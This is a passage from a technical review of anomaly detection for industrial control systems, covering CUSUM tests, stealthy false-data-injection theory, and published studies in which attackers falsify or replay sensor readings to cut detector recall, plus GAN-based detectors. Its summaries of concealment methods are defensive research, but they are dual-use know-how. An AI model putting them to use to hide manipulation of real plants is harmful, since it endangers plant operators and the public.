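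In this invented run, $h$ is 2:

| Step | Reading | Reading minus 0.25 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 2.10 (alarm) |

None of the six readings is unusual by itself. But a threshold of 2 is too low for a real plant. With one independent reading a second, a standard approximation gives a threshold of about 17.4 for one false alarm a day. The test then takes 66 seconds on average to detect a shift of 0.5. A test on single readings with the same number of false alarms would take almost three hours.

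This version detects only upward shifts, so downward shifts need a second total. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead add up absolute residuals, the sizes of the differences between predicted and observed readings, so one total covers both directions. They reviewed earlier detectors for control systems and found that the vast majority tested each residual separately. This discards recent history, which Bourazas (2026) says in *Statistical Process Control* contains useful information.

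The same idea works on the output of a GAN. Kar and Chakrabortty (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence based Approach for Identification and Mitigation of Cyber-Attacks*, average the discriminator's scores over the last $d$ windows of data from a power grid. With higher scores meaning less normal, their rule raises an alarm if

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\big(1 - D(x_{t-i})\big) > 0.5$$

where $D(x)$ is again the discriminator's estimate that a window is real. They tested it on a simulated grid with 16 generators, with $d = 4$. Individual scores sometimes fell on the wrong side of 0.5, both before and during the attack. The average removed these errors with little delay. They report that averaging fewer than three scores may barely help and that averaging more than six may delay detection.

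This is weak evidence about subtle manipulation. The attack added a random bias of 12% and drove the grid into growing oscillations, and the GAN had trained on both normal and falsified data. Neighbouring windows also shared four of their five time steps, so their errors were far from independent. Averaging smooths out errors in the scores, but it can't recover evidence that the discriminator can't detect.

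### Delay, correlation and drift

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect. If the mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations, the CUSUM test in the example needs about 95 minutes, and a tank may have overflowed by then. Lowering $k$ would shorten the delay for that shift, but the threshold would have to rise to keep false alarms at one a day.

The calculations above also treat readings as independent, which plant data rarely are. Suppose each reading has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, and the correlation fades steadily as readings get further apart. A hundred readings then determine the mean about as precisely as six independent ones. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate drops from 99.6% to 13%, and even the best weighted average reaches only 14%. Restoring recall to 99.6% takes about 1,900 readings, or about half an hour at one per second. If an engineer kept the threshold for independent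 readings, the false-positive rate would be 29%.

Correlation between successive readings can also help the defender. When readings normally change little from one to the next, a sudden offset causes an unusually large jump, which a detector that predicts each reading from the previous ones can catch. An offset introduced gradually causes much smaller jumps.

Slow drift is harder to deal with because healthy plants drift too. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of faults and attacks in cyber-physical systems, describes slow bias in sensors and gradual wear in pumps and valves. In the CUSUM example, a harmless drift of 0.1 standard deviations would cut the average time between false alarms from a day to about 95 minutes. Resetting the baseline regularly stops these alarms, but it also absorbs any manipulation that moves as slowly as the drift.

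The inequality covers this case too. Suppose the engineer wants a false-positive rate of at most $F$ in every acceptable condition of the plant, including a slightly worn one. The proof then applies to each condition separately, and the closest one sets the limit:

$$R \le F + \min_i \text{TV}(P_i, Q)$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of nominal data in condition $i$. If the manipulated readings match those of an acceptably worn pump, recall can't exceed $F$.

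### When the whole sequence looks nominal

Accumulating evidence over more readings does not help if the manipulated sequence has the nominal distribution. The ratio $q/p$ is then 1 for sequences of any length, so each new reading adds $\log 1 = 0$ to the evidence, and recall equals the false-positive rate regardless of the number of readings.

This requires much more than normal-looking individual readings. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, studied linear systems with Gaussian noise, monitored by a filter that predicts each measurement from the previous ones. In normal operation the prediction errors $z_t$ are independent. Under attack, the average evidence per step is

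$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[\,I(z_1,\dots,z_{t-1};\,z_t) + D(z_t\|z_t^{\text{nominal}})\,\big]$$

The first term, the mutual information, measures how much information the earlier errors contain about the next one. The second measures how far each error's own distribution has shifted. An attack can therefore be detectable because the errors have unusual values or because they occur in an unusual order.

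Suppose every prediction error keeps its nominal distribution, but successive errors now have a correlation of 0.5. The second term is zero and the first is 0.14 per reading, slightly more than the 0.125 from a shift of half a standard deviation. A CUSUM test for a change in the mean is unsuited to detecting this change, but a test for correlation between successive errors would detect it given enough data.

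### What control theorists mean by a stealthy attack

Some definitions of stealth are specific to one detector. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never trigger the detector, from hidden attacks, which trigger it exactly as often as normal operation does. A different detector might catch either kind.

Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector has a recall above its false-positive rate. They prove that this happens only when the KL divergence of the whole sequence is zero at every length. They also define a weaker level, $\epsilon$-stealthy, which limits how quickly the evidence can grow with each reading.

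Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, object that under such a limit the total evidence can keep growing until some detector can find the attack. They call an attack $\epsilon$-stealthy only if no detector's recall ever exceeds its false-positive rate by more than $\epsilon$. This is equivalent to requiring that the distributions of the whole record with and without the attack have a total variation distance of at most $\epsilon$.

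The shift of half a standard deviation adds 0.125 to the divergence with every independent reading, so it counts as stealthy under the first definition with $\epsilon = 0.125$, even though 100 readings are enough to detect it almost every time. Under the second definition with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is not stealthy even for one reading. To stay within that limit, a constant shift would have to be below about 0.025 standard deviations for 100 readings and 0.0025 for 10,000. The second definition seems better for a plant that keeps its records.

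How much harm a stealthy attack can do depends on what the attacker can change. In the setting of Bai and colleagues, the attacker alters control commands but not sensors, and a strictly stealthy attack can't make the estimate of the plant's state any worse. Because the sensor readings are not falsified, normal-looking readings are good evidence that the process is normal. Khazraei and Pajic consider an attacker who knows the plant's state and can falsify every sensor reading. They prove that for some plants that are unstable without their controller, this attacker can drive the physical state arbitrarily far from normal while keeping $\epsilon$ arbitrarily small. The readings no longer limit the damage because the attacker can make them look normal whatever the process is doing.

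### Damage before an alarm

Recall is not much use for judging a detector against an attacker who knows its threshold and always stays below it. Urbina and colleagues point out that such an attacker is undetected by definition, so recall is 0% at every threshold and all detectors look equally bad. They propose comparing detectors by the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time and by the expected time between false alarms. The better detector allows less deviation at the same false alarm rate.

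In one experiment on SWaT, the attacker could alter the sensor that measures the water's acidity. A pH below 5 would damage the plant's membranes and pipes. If the detector used a linear model of the process, an undetected attack could reach that level in less than three minutes, but with the best nonlinear model it would take more than five. The nonlinear model didn't prevent the damage, but it gave operators more time to notice the attack by other means.

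Another experiment used the same physical model to compare tests on a water tank that overflows if the true level rises 0.3 metres above the reported level. When the detector tested each residual separately, undetected attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. A CUSUM test prevented the overflow with one expected false alarm every 170 minutes, which is still about eight a day. That estimate comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three such alarms.

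Urbina and colleagues also recorded traffic at a working US water utility with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again limited the possible deviation better than separate tests. Models that used two strongly correlated signals outperformed models of one signal if the attacker could alter only one of the two.

Later work has adapted the measure to particular kinds of harm. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) uses the probability that critical variables leave a safe region. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) estimates how long an undetected attack would need to cause damage, and issues more urgent warnings as that time shrinks.

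All these measures depend on finding the worst undetected attack, which is hard to do for GAN-based detectors. An engineer can sometimes calculate the worst case exactly for a simple linear model, but usually has to search for it with a neural network. A search that finds only small undetected deviations doesn't rule out larger ones.

### Ranking threats to a detector with many sources

A plant with dozens of sensors has too many combinations to check one by one. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, published in October, propose a way to decide which to check first. They consider a detector that protects a second model, for example one that predicts whether a pump is failing. For each group of sensors that an attacker might control, they calculate

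$$\Gamma = \min \frac{\text{change in the detector's residual}}{\text{harmful change in the prediction}}$$

over all small changes to those sensors. A low $\Gamma$ means that an attacker could alter the prediction while showing the detector very little. If $\Gamma$ is zero, the detector is blind to some harmful change, at least to a first approximation.

The main test used 17 sensors on a laboratory hydraulic rig and a detector that monitors eight of the least variable combinations of the readings. The detector flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single sensor and 3.2% of normal cases. But when groups of one to four sensors were paired with prediction tasks, the detector was blind to some harmful change in 64.7% of the pairs. Its recall on random changes did not reveal this problem. When it monitored all 85 combinations of the readings, none of these exact blind spots remained.

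The ranking also depends on the decision being made. For one pair of sensors, $\Gamma$ varied by a factor of about 450 across the four prediction tasks, even with the same detector.

Chebolu and colleagues then used $\Gamma$ to choose which of 680 cases to test with an actual attack. Of these cases, 94 were real failures. The first ten tests found a median of four failures, compared with two when they ranked cases by closeness to the alarm threshold and none when they tested cases in random order. Ten random tests should find 1.4 failures on average, so the random result looks unlucky. Ranking by the sensitivity of the prediction alone, without considering the detector, also found four. Ranking by $\Gamma$ therefore has no clear advantage over this simpler method in finding failures, though it does show which changes the detector barely registers.

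$\Gamma$ does not predict the amount of damage. Its correlation with harm across all states and attacks on the rig was only −0.075, because it describes small changes around one typical state. The paper also covers GDN and TranAD but does not test a GAN. Neither GDN nor TranAD had an exact blind spot, but their values of $\Gamma$ still ranged from a few thousandths to more than 1,000.

### Misses that a better model could catch

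A better model can recover any evidence that is in the readings but missing from the anomaly score. For the two flow meters with a correlation of 0.95 and opposite errors of one standard deviation, the divergence for a single pair of readings is 20, and the best test at a 1% false-positive rate catches more than 99.99% of such pairs. Reducing the readings to their first principal component lowers the divergence to zero and the best possible recall to 1%. No processing step can increase the divergence, so later steps cannot restore evidence that the first one discards.

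Misses are avoidable in the same sense when they are caused by short windows, by ignoring the order of readings or by the discriminator's training objective. An engineer with examples of a manipulation can check for such misses by training an ordinary classifier to separate those examples from nominal data. If the classifier reaches 80% recall at 1% false positives on new data, the total variation distance must be at least about 0.79, and a detector that catches only 5% at the same false positive rate is failing to use most of the evidence. If the classifier fails, the result is inconclusive, since a better one might succeed.

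A detector trained only on nominal data won't recover all of this evidence, even with a perfect model, because it has no information about what the manipulation looks like. Suppose an attacker shifts the readings of 50 independent sensors by a combined five standard deviations in one direction. A test designed for that direction detects 99.6% of such cases at a 1% false-positive rate, while a test that treats all directions alike detects less than half.

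A passive detector cannot catch a manipulation if the whole falsified record has the same distribution as nominal operation, or as some other condition that operators accept as normal. It also cannot catch a small enough manipulation in time if the damage happens before enough evidence has accumulated. Urbina and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an attacker controls every sensor and actuator and the readings match what the detector expects while the process moves to an unsafe state. Detecting this attack requires information from outside the falsified readings, such as an additional sensor the attacker does not control or the plant's response to a deliberate test signal.

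## What happened to recall when readings were falsified

Several research groups have measured how far recall falls when an attacker falsifies the readings sent to a detector to hide an anomaly in the process. Nearly all the detectors they tested were autoencoders, prediction models or classifiers. The only GANs they tested were discriminators for images of handwritten digits.

### An autoencoder on BATADAL and WADI

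*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested an autoencoder trained on readings from normal operation. The detector averages the squared reconstruction error over all sensors and then over 45 minutes for BATADAL or one minute for WADI. It raises an alarm when this average exceeds the 99.5th percentile of the errors on the training data. When attacks were not concealed, the detector had a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.90 on BATADAL, and a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.77 on WADI. The false-positive rate was 1% on both.

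The attacker in these tests alters readings on their way to the supervisory computer while the disturbance in the plant continues. BATADAL's original recording already contains some concealment, so Erba and colleagues simulated its attacks again without concealment, with a reading every 15 minutes. For WADI they used the 82 sensors in the first two stages of the process. The table gives recall on readings recorded during attacks.

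| What the attacker could read and change | Knew the detector? | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no concealment) | – | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replaying old readings | No | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | Yes | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors | No | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Read all, change one controller's sensors, replaying old readings | No | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Read all, change one controller's sensors | Yes | 0.34 | 0.12 |
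| Read all, change one controller's sensors | No | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Read and change only one controller's sensors | No | 0.39 | 0.45 |

The zero in the second row is due to the attack rather than the autoencoder. If every sensor replays a recording of normal operation, the falsified readings have the same distribution as normal ones, and no passive detector can have a recall much above its false-positive rate. The exceptions are the start and end of the replay, where readings may jump. Such jumps might explain why recall on WADI was 0.07 and not 0.01.

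Recall could fall below the other figures, since Erba and colleagues say their attacks are not necessarily optimal. The figures are also noisy. When the attacker without knowledge of the detector learned from only 5% of the nominal data, recall on BATADAL was 0.22, higher than with all the data, as expected. On WADI it was 0.24, lower than the 0.31 with all the data. Less information should not help an attacker, so a difference of 0.07 on WADI may mean very little.

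Concealment also makes the remaining alarms less trustworthy, because false alarms continue during normal operation. If the false-positive rate stays the same, a fall in recall from 0.68 to 0.07 lowers precision on WADI from 77% to about 26%.

Erba and colleagues then repeated five of the WADI attacks on the physical testbed, using 62 sensors read every 10 seconds. The detector caught four of the five when the attacker did not conceal them, and none when the attacker could falsify every sensor. It had also raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation, so it was not simply insensitive.

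### Control of a few sensors

An attacker with knowledge of the detector could reduce recall to 0.12 by falsifying only four of WADI's 82 sensors. Falsifying 15 sensors reduced recall as much as falsifying all 82. These are the best cases for the attacker, who could choose the most useful sensors, but falsifying only a single controller's sensors also reduced recall to 0.12.

One likely reason is that the detector averages errors over all sensors. Suppose an attack raises the squared error of four sensors to 1 while the other 78 stay at 0.01. The average is 4.78/82 = 0.058, well above a threshold of 0.02. If the attacker makes those four sensors appear normal, the average returns to 0.01, so falsifying four of the 82 readings is enough to avoid detection.

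The other 78 sensors still report true values, which may no longer agree with the four false ones. A detector that gave more weight to disagreements that are rarer in normal operation, as the squared Mahalanobis distance does, might detect a mismatch too small to affect a plain average. These misses may be avoidable, unlike those under a full replay.

Replaying old readings on some of BATADAL's sensors made the detector raise more alarms, because the old readings no longer matched the true ones from the other sensors. Recall rose above the original 0.60 and fell only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 variables. However, replaying the sensors of one controller lowered recall to 0.36, and on WADI, replaying three or more chosen sensors also lowered it. Erba and colleagues' results are therefore more mixed than their conclusion that replay fails if the attacker controls less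 than 95% of the sensors. Broken correlations help a detector catch replay only if the replayed sensors are closely related to untouched ones and the detector has learned the relation.

Erba and colleagues also tested the falsified BATADAL readings on two detectors the attacker had not prepared for, an LSTM with a recall of 0.63 and a convolutional network with a recall of 0.67. Recall fell for both, and it fell further for the LSTM than for the convolutional network or the autoencoder.

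### Three kinds of consistency

Erba and Tippenhauer (2020), in *No Need to Know Physics*, asked what a detector has to check in order to notice falsified readings. They start from a standard description of a physical process with linear behaviour:

$$s_{k+1} = A s_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C s_k + H u_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, $u_k$ the commands to its actuators and $y_k$ the sensor readings. The matrices $A$, $B$, $C$ and $H$ hold fixed coefficients.

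Spatial consistency means that readings taken at the same moment agree, as $C$ and $H$ require. A flow meter that reports 2 cubic metres an hour through a closed valve violates it. Temporal consistency means that readings change over time as $A$ and $B$ allow, so a tank level cannot jump by 200 millimetres in a second. Statistical consistency means that each sensor keeps its usual average, spread and noise.

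A detector can catch some falsifications only by combining the first two checks. Suppose a tank has a floor area of 10 square metres, an inflow of 2.0 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.5. Its level should rise by 50 millimetres an hour. A reported rise of 200 millimetres an hour and both flows may each be normal for this tank at other times, so a detector can find the contradiction only by comparing the change in level with the flows.

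Erba and Tippenhauer tested four detectors, none of them a GAN. PASAD compares the recent history of one sensor with a cluster of normal histories. The second extracts rules that always hold in normal operation. The third, following Urbina and colleagues, predicts a sensor's next reading from its previous 20 and applies a CUSUM test to the errors. The fourth is a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that received three sensor readings and the same sensors' readings 100 steps later.

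The attacker could falsify all the readings a detector received but knew neither the physics of the plant nor the detector's thresholds. Some of the falsified signals were so crude that a human operator would easily have noticed them.

| Detector | Data | Recall before | Lowest recall, crude signals | Recall, old normal readings on all sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD | SWaT, one level sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
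| Rules | BATADAL, 43 variables | 0.47 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Prediction with CUSUM | BATADAL, one pressure sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| SVM | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first three detectors failed on signals that no working plant would produce, so the falsifications that detectors miss are not always small. A detector's score can measure something other than plausibility. The prediction-based detector, for example, produces small errors for any signal that is easy to predict, whether or not it makes physical sense. Haloui and colleagues' results for the digits 1 and 7 suggest that a GAN's residual could have the same weakness.

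Some crude signals raised recall instead. One raised the rule-based detector's recall from 0.47 to 0.49, and another raised the prediction-based detector's recall from 0.28 to 0.31. An attacker who does not know the detector therefore runs some risk of making the attack easier to detect.

An attacker who controlled only four of the 43 variables reduced the rule-based detector's recall to about 0.01, even though its design covers both relations between sensors and changes over time. Its rules apply only under certain conditions, and readings that meet none of these conditions cannot break a rule. A designer could close this gap by treating such readings as suspicious.

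To learn why the SVM held up, Erba and Tippenhauer removed parts of its input. Without the later readings, one of the crude signals reduced its recall from 1.00 to 0, while the others still failed to evade detection. When the SVM received both readings from only one sensor, every falsified signal reduced recall to 0. Its training on examples of attacks could also have explained its resistance, but a version trained only on normal data resisted the same signals. The combination of spatial and temporal information therefore seems to have protected it.

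A replay on one of the three sensors left the SVM's recall at 0.96, and a replay on two left it at 0.77. Comparing readings 100 steps apart did not expose the jumps at the start and end of a full replay.

The SVM had the easiest test of the four detectors. It monitored three simulated sensors, and its accuracy and error rates imply that about half of the test data came from attacks. Erba and Tippenhauer rebuilt two of the other detectors because the original programs were not available. They could not reproduce the rule-based detector's published results on SWaT or WADI, so their version's failure on BATADAL may be weaker evidence that the original would fail.

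Erba and Tippenhauer (2022) later tested a wider range of detectors in *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks*. They found the six they tested generally susceptible to concealment attacks, and attacks designed for neural networks transferred surprisingly well to other kinds of detector. In *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, they report that an attacker who knows the detector can completely evade many types, including some that use no neural network.

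### Fourteen detectors and an attacker who can query them

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger comparison that tested 14 detectors on SWaT and BATADAL. The attacker could change sensor readings but not actuator states, and had to keep the readings within valid ranges and consistent over time. The attacker did not know the model but could submit readings and see whether the detector raised an alert.

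Recall fell to zero or almost zero for ten of the 14 detectors. An LSTM autoencoder on SWaT went from 0.80 to 0.0001 and a convolutional network from 0.99 to 0. A one-class SVM that received windows of four readings went from 0.69 to 0. That last result limits what a designer can conclude from the resilient SVM. Combining spatial and temporal information was enough against crude signals, but a similar detector failed against an attacker who could try out changes and observe the response.

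Ghosh and colleagues single out two detectors, an SVM and a simple neural network, as having kept some robustness. The SVM's recall rose from 0.85 to 1.00, but its precision fell to 0.1214, exactly the share of attacked readings in SWaT, so it must have flagged every reading. The neural network had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.27, which means it flagged about 37% of normal readings. The attacker in this study also tried to cause false alarms and succeeded with both detectors, so neither would have been much use to an operator.

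The study's other apparent success is also doubtful. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether changes prepared for one detector would fool another. They found a success rate of 90% for one pair of detectors on SWaT but only 12.14% for another, and concluded that attacks transfer poorly between detectors that handle time differently. The lower figure is again exactly the share of readings that were attacked. A detector that labelled every reading normal would misclassify that same share, so the low rate may mean that the detector missed every attacked reading and raised no false alarms.

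This attacker is more realistic at some plants than at others. Erba and colleagues ruled out such queries because each one could raise an alarm. That would be less of a problem for an attacker with a copy of the detector or access to its alert log.

### Changes of a tenth of a standard deviation

The concealment studies show that large falsifications can go unnoticed, but most do not limit how far a reading may move. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) let the attacker change any reading by at most 0.1 standard deviations. The attacker knew the whole model in one version of the test and had only a simpler model of a similar kind in the other.

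Tariq and colleagues tested three detectors. MTAD-GAT, which learns relations between sensors as a graph, was tested on two spacecraft datasets and one from computer servers. When the attacker knew the model, its F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.69, from 0.89 to 0.78 and from nearly 1.00 to 0.67. When the attacker didn't, F1 fell somewhat less, to between 0.73 and 0.82. For CLMPPCA, which predicts readings from a Korean satellite, the attack multiplied prediction errors by more than 40 in some subsystems, so the detector flagged everything. When Tariq and colleagues reported the problem to the satellite's operators, who were using CLMPPCA at the time, the operators reproduced it and took the system offline.

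These are mostly failures of precision. The perturbations were chosen to increase the models' errors, and in an error-based detector a larger error means a higher anomaly score. The results therefore show that tiny changes to the data can greatly change a score, but they give little direct evidence about recall. If some changes affect the score this strongly, others could plausibly lower it.

The results for the third detector, MSCRED, contradict each other. Tariq and colleagues write that it flagged every window as anomalous, and their plot supports this. But their table reports a precision of 0.485, a recall of 0.500 and an F1 of 0.492 under the stronger attack. A detector that called every window normal, and so missed every anomaly, would get those scores if 97% of windows were normal and each measure were averaged over the normal and anomalous classes. If MSCRED had flagged everything,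 its averaged precision would be below 0.02. MSCRED was useless in either case, but its results cannot be counted as evidence of low recall.

### GAN discriminators on images

Smutny (2025) measured how large a change has to be before a GAN's discriminator detects it. Smutny trained a separate GAN on 1,000 images of each handwritten digit, then discarded the generators. Each discriminator scored 2,000 new images of its own digit, half of which had an added pattern. A factor called epsilon set the pattern's strength.

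With a fixed threshold of zero, the discriminators struggled to detect any pattern weaker than 0.10. Smutny then set each discriminator's threshold to its average score on separate clean images. With these thresholds, all the discriminators detected every altered image once epsilon reached 0.2 or 0.3, depending on the digit. Each discriminator worked alone in these tests and, as with sensor data, large changes were detected and small ones missed.

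The improvement also brought more false alarms. If the scores of clean images are spread evenly around their average, a threshold at the average flags about half of them, so a recall of, say, 60% on weak patterns would be only slightly better than guessing. Smutny considers false alarms a minor problem because a person can review a few extra training images. At a plant that scores a window every 10 seconds, the same threshold would produce more than 4,000 false alarms a day.

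Two other observations agree with the theory of how discriminators lose small deviations. Smutny removed the final step that turns the discriminator's output into a probability, because that probability was often near 0.99 for correct and incorrect images alike. The discriminator trained on the digit 4 also scored images of 1 and 9 higher than images of 4, so its score did not measure distance from its training data.

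The patterns in this experiment were meant to corrupt a classifier trained on the images, not to deceive the discriminator. An attacker who targeted the discriminator might be able to escape it with less subtle changes. Images of single digits also lack the time order and physical relationships that a detector in a plant can use, so the values of 0.10 and 0.2 cannot be converted into millimetres or litres.

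### From these detectors to GANs

There appears to be no published test in which an attacker falsifies sensor readings to evade the GAN-based detectors MAD-GAN, FID-GAN or TadGAN. None of the eight earlier evasion studies that Ghosh and colleagues list targets a GAN detector. *Budgeted Adversarial Attack against Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) uses SWaT and WADI and limits the attacker to selected sensors, but its targets are GDN and a variant of it. Researchers have tested USAD with random noise, which resembles a sensor fault more than an attack. Li and colleagues list choosing the window length and unstable training as open problems for MAD-GAN, but do not mention evasion.

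The autoencoder results apply best to FID-GAN and USAD, which also reconstruct windows with autoencoders and so produce the same kind of error that the attackers in Erba and colleagues' study reduced. The results apply less closely to MAD-GAN, which gets its residual from a search, but that search still seeks the best fit to any window, including a falsified one.

Whether the discriminator would make up for a deceived residual is unknown. In MAD-GAN's combined score, with weight $\lambda$ and threshold $\tau$, a window whose residual looks normal still raises an alarm if

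$$1 - D(x) > \frac{\tau - \lambda\,\text{Res}}{1-\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a threshold of 0.10 and a residual of 0.03, the discriminator's estimate $D(x)$ would have to fall below 0.83 for the detector to flag the window. A normal window might have an estimate of 0.90, so a moderate drop would be enough.

A discriminator might help detect fabricated readings, because it learns to recognise synthetic data. An attacker who tries only to keep the reconstruction error low might leave traces that a discriminator could detect. But the discriminator has learned the mistakes of one generator, and fabricated readings may not contain them. If the attacker instead replays genuine readings on every sensor, there is nothing synthetic to recognise.

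MAD-GAN receives windows of all sensors, which gives it the two kinds of information that the resilient SVM needed. But it reduces those windows to principal components, which may discard much of what the spatial check needs. The SVM's resistance to crude signals is therefore a better reason to change MAD-GAN's input than to trust the detector as it is.

A direct test would need little new data, because Erba and colleagues have published their version of BATADAL without concealment. An engineer could train a GAN on its year of normal operation, set the thresholds on normal readings held back from training, and measure recall as the attacker gains control of more sensors. Reporting recall for the residual alone, the discriminator alone and the two combined, at the same false-positive rate, would show whether the discriminator adds any protection.

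## Training the discriminator on synthetic near-normal anomalies

A discriminator learns the boundary of normal operation only if some of its negative examples lie just outside it. An ordinary generator stops supplying such examples as it improves, because its synthetic windows of sensor data become like the normal data, and the best discriminator's output for them approaches one half. Several research groups have therefore changed the generator's objective so that it produces near-boundary samples, which are synthetic windows just outside the normal data.

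An example with a single sensor, whose nominal readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, illustrates what this could achieve. One generator's output nearly matches those readings, with a standard deviation of 1.05. Another generator produces half its readings around −3 and half around 3, each group with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table gives the optimal discriminator's estimate of the probability that a reading is real.

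| Reading | Generator that nearly matches the data | Generator just outside the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.512 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.501 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.466 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 0.097 | 0.999 |

Between readings of 1 and 3, the estimate now falls from 0.999 to 0.011, which a network can learn far more easily than a fall from 0.501 to 0.409. However, the reading of 7 in the last row is so far beyond the generated ones that even the thin tail of the nominal distribution has a higher density there, so the optimal discriminator classifies it as real. A trained network would probably extrapolate from its negatives at 3 and 4 and reject the reading, but the objective does not require this. Adding a few distant negatives would be an easy safeguard. They would not sharpen the boundary, because outliers far from the data do not affect where it falls, as *Generative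 Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (2018) points out.

### Fence GAN

Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, keep the two networks of an ordinary GAN and change both objectives. The generator minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left|\alpha - D(G(z_i))\right| + \beta \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert G(z_i)-\mu\rVert\right)^{-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples in a batch and $\mu$ is their average. The first term is lowest when the discriminator gives the samples a score of $\alpha$, a target between 0 and 1 that defines the boundary. Samples deep inside the data score above the target and samples far outside score below it, so both raise the loss. The second term, with weight $\beta$, pushes samples away from their common centre so that they don't all settle at one spot on the boundary.

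The discriminator minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[-\log D(x_i) - \gamma\log(1-D(G(z_i)))\big]$$

with $\gamma$ at most 1. A small $\gamma$ makes mistakes on real data costlier than mistakes on generated data, which keeps the boundary from bending into the nominal region. Each training round updates the generator once, then draws fresh random numbers and a batch of real data and updates the discriminator once. After training, the discriminator's output alone decides whether an input is anomalous.

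The weight $\gamma$ changes the optimal discriminator to $p_{\text{data}}/(p_{\text{data}}+\gamma p_g)$. For handwritten digits, Ngo and colleagues set both the target score $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 0.1. The optimal discriminator then gives the target score only where generated samples are 90 times as common as real ones, so samples with that score should lie far from the real data.

The second term does not guarantee even coverage, because two clumps of samples on opposite sides of the data have the same average distance from their centre as a complete ring. In a two-dimensional test, Ngo and colleagues obtained a tight ring with well-chosen settings, but with other settings the samples gathered in one small region, enclosed the data loosely or mixed with it. These failures are easy to see on a two-dimensional plot but not in a window of 150 values, and plant operators without recorded attacks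 have no direct way to tune the three settings.

Fence GAN had the largest area under the precision-recall curve of the methods compared for all but one left-out digit. It also did well on 1 and 7, which are hard for other GAN-based detectors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, its AUC was at least 60% for every left-out class, which is a modest result. When ships were left out, for example, the discriminator's average score was 0.521 for ships and 0.505 for aeroplanes, which were part of the normal data, so the typical aeroplane looked slightly more abnormal than the typical ship. The scores of the generated images should all have been 0.5 but covered the whole range.

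For KDD99, Ngo and colleagues trained on the attack records, which are the majority in that dataset, and treated harmless connections as the anomaly. They reported a precision of 95.4% and a recall of 96.9%, so the recall is the share of harmless connections that the detector picked out. They did not test plant data or subtle manipulation. *Tail of Distribution GAN (TailGAN)* (2021) describes leaving out a class as the usual test in this field, but a left-out class is a poor substitute for a manipulation chosen to stay near the boundary.

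### A deliberately bad generator

The theory behind this approach comes from image classification. In *Good Semi-supervised Learning That Requires a Bad GAN*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2017) used a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones to train a discriminator that sorts images into the real classes plus one class for fakes. They proved that a perfect generator does not improve the classification. A "complement generator", which produces samples only where real data are sparse, forces the discriminator to place its boundaries in those regions.

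The proof depends on how densely the generated samples fill the sparse regions. Suppose every point in these regions is within $\epsilon$ of a generated sample, and the discriminator's weight vector for each class has length at most $C$. Then any real class scores below $C\epsilon$ there, while the fake class always scores 0. With $C = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, real classes score below 0.02 and the boundary is nearly correct. If $\epsilon$ rises to 0.5, a real class could score almost 1, and the discriminator might accept the point as real.

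Their generator minimises

$$-H(p_g) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\log p(x)\,\mathbb{1}[p(x)>\rho]\big] + \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}f(x)\right\rVert^2$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the samples are, so the first term rewards variety. In the second term, $p(x)$ is the density of real data at $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ applies a penalty only to samples whose density exceeds $\rho$. The third term keeps the average features $f$ of generated and real images close, so that the samples stay near the data. Training begins with a separate model that estimates $p(x)$. This model then stays fixed while the generator and discriminator train alternately.

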